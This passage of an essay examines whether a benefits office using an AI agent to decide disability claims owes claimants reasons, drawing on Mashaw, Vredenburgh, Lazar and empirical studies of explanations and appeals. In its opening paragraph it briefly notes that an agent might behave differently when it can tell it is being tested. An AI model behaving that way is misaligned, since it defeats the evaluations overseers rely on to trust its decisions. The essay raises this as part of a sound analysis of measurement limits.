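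Simulation can provide some evidence before anyone is at risk. The office could write files for imaginary claimants in which the right answer is certain, including rare cases that might not occur for years. But if the agent passed 1,000 such tests without a disastrous error, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 30 a year among 10,000 claims. Even that limit assumes that real files resemble the imaginary ones and that the agent behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested.

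Repeating a task with different systems is a good way to compare them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The comparison was possible because anyone can time a program. Rerunning a disability claim on two versions of the agent shows where they differ, but someone still has to find out which version is right.

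The office can also record the agent's stated probabilities now and score them when the two-year reviews arrive. These are real results, but if the supplier releases a new version every three months, they will be for an agent eight versions out of date. The office could run the latest version on the old files and compare its answers with what happened, but, as in the bail study, this works only for people whom the old version approved. The office can therefore check whether a stricter version would refuse the right people, but to check whether a more generous one would approve the right people, it needs doctors to examine some of those it refused.

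## Whether people are owed reasons when the decision is correct

Suppose the benefits office solves its measurement problem. Doctors re-examine a large random sample of claimants every quarter. After three years, they have found 3% of the AI agent's decisions wrong, compared with 8% for the office's best official. But the agent gives no reasons. A claimant is told only "We have refused your claim", and the doctors later confirm that the refusal was correct.

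More measurement can't show whether the office owes her anything else, because people on both sides of that argument can accept all these figures.

### The argument from dignity

American courts usually treat reasons as a way to avoid mistakes. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about stopping welfare payments, the Supreme Court required officials to state their reasons so as to show that they had relied only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped, the Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. In simplified form, a safeguard is worth having if

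*r* × *L* > *B*

where *r* is the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision, *L* is the person's loss from one, and *B* is the cost of the safeguard. If the agent were never wrong, *r* would be zero, and the office could stop giving reasons to save the postage.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw rejects this approach. In *Reasoned Administration* (2007), he argues that people make sense of their own lives by having reasons for what they do. An authority that coerces someone without giving reasons treats her as "a mere object of the law or political power", although she can weigh reasons and answer them. Elections give citizens very little control over individual officials, so a citizen who disagrees with a decision can accept it as legitimate only if she can see how it might serve a shared purpose. On this view, the one-line letter wrongs the claimant even though the refusal was correct.

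Mashaw's right to reasons would also cover people who have no hearing or appeal, such as residents who want a regulator to act against a company that is harming them. Courts could not enforce the right every time, so he would leave some of the enforcement to ombudsmen and auditors.

Mashaw says that officials' authority rests largely on their expertise, and that their reasons are the only evidence that they used it. An accurate agent weakens this part of his case, because three years of checks by doctors would be another kind of evidence. His argument would then have to rest almost entirely on respect for the claimant.

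It is hard to say how much that respect should weigh. Cass (1986), reviewing an earlier book by Mashaw, pointed out that claims to respect compete with other claims and that there is no obvious way to compare them. If making the agent give reasons raised its error rate from 3% to 4%, adding 100 wrong decisions a year, the office could not use Mashaw's theory to decide whether to accept the increase. Mashaw also counts accuracy as part of respect, because people cannot plan their lives around officials who ignore the facts.

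Mashaw quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's answer to complaints about the burden of giving reasons: "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." With an opaque system, reasons may not exist in a form that anyone can state. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want from automated systems, especially explanations that give reasons, are often difficult or impossible to get.

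### Reasons that help people plan

The one-line letter also has a more practical problem. Suppose the rules require an illness to have lasted twelve months, and the claimant has been ill for eight. The agent was right to refuse her. If she knew why, she would apply again in four months. Without the reason, she may conclude that her illness isn't serious enough, never reapply, and lose a benefit she was about to qualify for.

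In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases such a right on this kind of need. She uses the term "informed self-advocacy" for people's ability to plan around an institution's rules, challenge its mistakes and have a say in what the rules should be. She argues that people have a right to explanations where an institution has serious power over them that they can't realistically avoid, provided that explanations are necessary to protect this ability and the burden is tolerable.

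People often need more than evidence about a decision to know how to respond to it. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same information would not have known what to do with it unless they also knew why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

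Vredenburgh has a fairly modest explanation in mind. An institution has to describe its rules in general terms, say why they are appropriate, and tell people what usually leads to the result they want. It doesn't have to set out every step of a calculation or a decision-maker's private motives. The explanation must be true, because people will act on it. She would also provide free experts, since few people have time to master every institution that affects them.

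People may object to a rule even if it makes accurate predictions. Taylor gives the example of British students in 2020, when automated calculations replaced final exams during the pandemic. The calculations factored in each school's expected performance, and students at weaker schools received lower grades. A school's record may well help predict its students' results. A student could still argue that her grade should depend on her own work, but only if she knew that the calculation used her school's record.

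### Whom the powerful have to answer to

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that citizens, more than the refused claimant, need an explanation. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), he says that power has to serve good ends, follow proper limits and be held by people with the authority to use it. An accurate agent meets only the first condition. Citizens must be able to find out whether the other two are met, and they can't do that if the powerful are unable to explain how they decide.

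Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret system to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. A constable then orders someone to pick up litter. The constable may have been properly chosen, but since nobody can verify it, Lazar doubts the order gives anyone a reason to obey.

He accepts that a person who gets the right decision often has no complaint about it, but he thinks the rest of the community does, because it has a right to control who exercises power and how. So the office would not need to explain every decision, but would have to be able to explain its system to a reasonably competent citizen. It could do much of this by publishing something like Caputo's dossier, along with the eligibility rules and the name of whoever authorised the agent. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that the public needs to understand the rules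 governing an AI system, whatever its measured accuracy, but not how it produces each output.

The claimant therefore needs Vredenburgh's argument, not Lazar's, to justify a better letter. A published list of rules isn't enough, because she has to know which rule she failed to meet.

Lazar also responds to the example of medicines that work for unknown reasons. Patients can accept these medicines because trials have tested them, and because patients have grounds to trust their doctors, who want the same thing they do. The imagined office has good tests, but it also has a budget and may want to refuse more people than the law allows. Citizens would want to know whether anyone had told the agent to save money, even if the agent's error rate looked low.

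### The claimant who would rather have the right answer

Someone the office wrongly refuses would presumably prefer the correct decision to a page of good reasons. Over 10,000 claims, the agent that gives no reasons makes 300 wrong decisions, while officials as good as the best one would make 800. To match the agent, the officials' reasons would have to help get 500 of those 800 errors corrected. That is very unlikely when nine in ten people who are refused don't appeal, and nobody appeals against a wrong approval.

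Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a general right to explanations on similar grounds. They argue that in most cases explanations are unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from them. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal a wrong decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead.

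These are good arguments against choosing a much less accurate system for the sake of its reasons. They don't help the claimant who has been ill for eight months, since she already has the right answer. The office can often avoid choosing between accuracy and reasons. It could let the agent decide and have separate software check the simple criteria, such as how long the illness has lasted, so that the letter could at least name any she failed. If the decision depended on how much her pain limits her, the office might have no faithful reason to give. It could still tell her the rule, list the evidence the agent received, and admit that it can't say how the agent weighed it.

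A further objection is that reasons are only a courtesy if nobody can use them. Vredenburgh partly agrees, because people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision they can't appeal. But an appeals process is also of little use to people who don't know whether they have grounds to appeal. Mashaw thinks people are owed that courtesy even if they can't use the reasons.

### What makes people accept a decision

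Psychologists have studied whether a fair process makes people more willing to accept a bad result. In the 1970s, Thibaut and Walker ran experiments in which students played rival companies in a game and faced a trial for spying. In some trials each side had its own lawyer present its case, and in others a single investigator presented both cases. Students were more satisfied when each side had its own lawyer, even if they lost.

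Tyler studied the question outside the laboratory by interviewing 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and about half of them again a year later, about their dealings with the police and the courts. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy was more closely related to whether they thought the procedure had been fair than to whether they had got what they wanted. But these were survey answers, and people who already respected the police may have been more likely to see their treatment as fair.

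Both studies were mainly about being heard and treated properly, and neither tested the effect of written reasons. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) does quote a passage in which Tyler recommends that authorities give reasons to show they have listened. The paper also notes that explanations matter most to people who lose. A 2003 meta-analysis of 54 samples by Shaw, Wild and Colquitt provides good support for this. Explanations made people judge decisions as fairer and respond better to them, especially after an unfavourable result.

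Research on automated decisions points the same way. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people rated decisions as fairer when they received clear, individual reasons, whether a person or a machine had decided. The reasons also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. In experiments that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia published in 2022, Americans considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave easier-to-interpret decisions.

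People also tend to see a decision as fairer when it favors them. In 2020, Wang, Harper and Zhu described to online workers an algorithm that decides who qualifies for better work, and told some that they had passed and others that they had failed. Those who passed rated the algorithm as fairer, and the result affected ratings more than learning that the algorithm was biased against particular groups. A company could therefore make its system look fairer by approving more people.

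### When empty explanations work as well

Explanations can raise acceptance without telling people anything. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a plain request, and 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information. The empty reason made no difference when the person had twenty pages. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a nutrition app that offered real explanations, empty ones or none. People trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, although a study this small could easily have missed a difference.

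Shaw and colleagues also found that excuses worked better than justifications. An office may calm a claimant more by writing "the rules left us no choice" than by defending its judgement, even if the rules allowed a different decision.

Wrong explanations can also be persuasive. DHInsights reports an experiment in which people without medical training judged skin conditions with an AI's help. Written explanations from a language model improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right but reduced it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong, the largest drop for any type of explanation tested. The participants were diagnosing pictures, not reacting to a decision about themselves, so a claimant who knows her own illness might be harder to mislead.

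This weakens any argument for reasons that relies on acceptance. If the office wants people to regard it as legitimate, a friendly letter that gives no real reasons may do nearly as well as an honest one, at less cost. It may even suit the office better, because people who accept a wrong refusal don't appeal. Satisfaction surveys can't show whether an office deserves trust or is just good at writing letters.

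Lazar and Mashaw can avoid this problem because they ask whether people have good grounds to accept a decision, not how many accept it. Lazar says explicitly that a feeling of understanding is not enough. But then they can't use the research on procedural justice to prove their view. That research shows that people want reasons but are poor at recognising whether they have received any.

### Whether reasons help people overturn wrong decisions

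An explanation is better judged by whether it helps the right people to object. Some evidence comes from a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, in which about 1,000 people went through their credit reports with a trained assistant. About a quarter found errors serious enough to dispute, and the credit agencies then changed something for about four in five of them. This supports Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts. But the study had no comparison group without an assistant, and the participants saw their whole file, which is more than a statement of reasons.

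Health insurance shows that explaining a refusal in writing may achieve little by itself. American insurers that run private Medicare plans must explain their refusals in writing. According to the health research organisation KFF, they fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against about 12% of these refusals, and the insurers reversed about 82% of those appealed. Many of the other refusals were probably wrong too, though perhaps a smaller share. Poor letters may be part of the problem. In 2018, the health department's inspector general reported that federal auditors had faulted 45% of the contracts they examined for refusal letters with incomplete or incorrect information.

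Expert help doesn't always change the result either. Greiner and Pattanayak used a lottery to decide which people in unemployment benefit appeals would be offered free help from Harvard law students. The offer had no clear effect on how often people won, and it delayed their cases. Many of those without an offer found help elsewhere, which would have hidden some of the benefit. Everyone in the lottery already had an appeal under way, so the study can't show whether advice would lead more people to start one.

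None of these studies isolates the effect of reasons. The benefits office could do so by sending different letters at random. Suppose that 10% of its refusals are wrong, as estimated from the doctors' checks, and that it sends each of three letters to 2,000 people. The results might be:

| Letter | Appeals by the 200 wrongly refused | Appeals by the 1,800 correctly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
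| One line | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| The rule she failed and the evidence used | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Kind but vague | 10 | 90 | 100 |

An office that wanted fewer appeals would choose the vague letter, which leaves 190 wrong refusals unchallenged. The specific letter leaves 140 unchallenged and also spares 90 people a hopeless appeal. If a real trial found no difference between the specific letter and the single line, the argument that giving reasons helps correct errors would be much weaker, and the office would do better to spend the money on more checks.

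The person who hears the appeal may also be too easily persuaded by the agent's reasons. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which people screened proposals with an AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended rejection, a persuasive explanation made them more likely to agree, and they turned down more proposals that experts thought worth pursuing. An official who hears an appeal should therefore read the medical file and form a provisional view before reading the agent's reasons.

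### Who has to give the reasons

The duty to give reasons falls on the office, which already has to answer for the agent's decisions. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, agrees that the agency stays fully responsible, but suspects that people who would be satisfied with a standard paragraph from an official they trust may not be satisfied with one from a machine.

The agent can't answer some questions the claimant might ask. It could tell her that she has been ill for eight months and needed twelve. The legislators or ministers who made the rule would have to explain why it requires twelve, and the head of disability claims would have to explain why the office lets software decide. Lazar wants explanations to show what each person contributed and to trace the authority for a decision back to the public. He warns that contractors who turn a law into software may change the law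 without authority.

Lazar and Vredenburgh both extend the duty to private companies that have enough power over people's lives. Lazar doubts that a company can escape it by pointing to terms and conditions its customers accepted, because people who can't reasonably do without a service haven't freely agreed to its rules.

The office will depend on its supplier for some of the answers, such as what data the agent learned from. It can require these in the contract, but it still has a duty to the claimant if the supplier won't provide them. If the office can't get enough information to explain its decisions, it should find another supplier or have officials decide when to refuse a claim.
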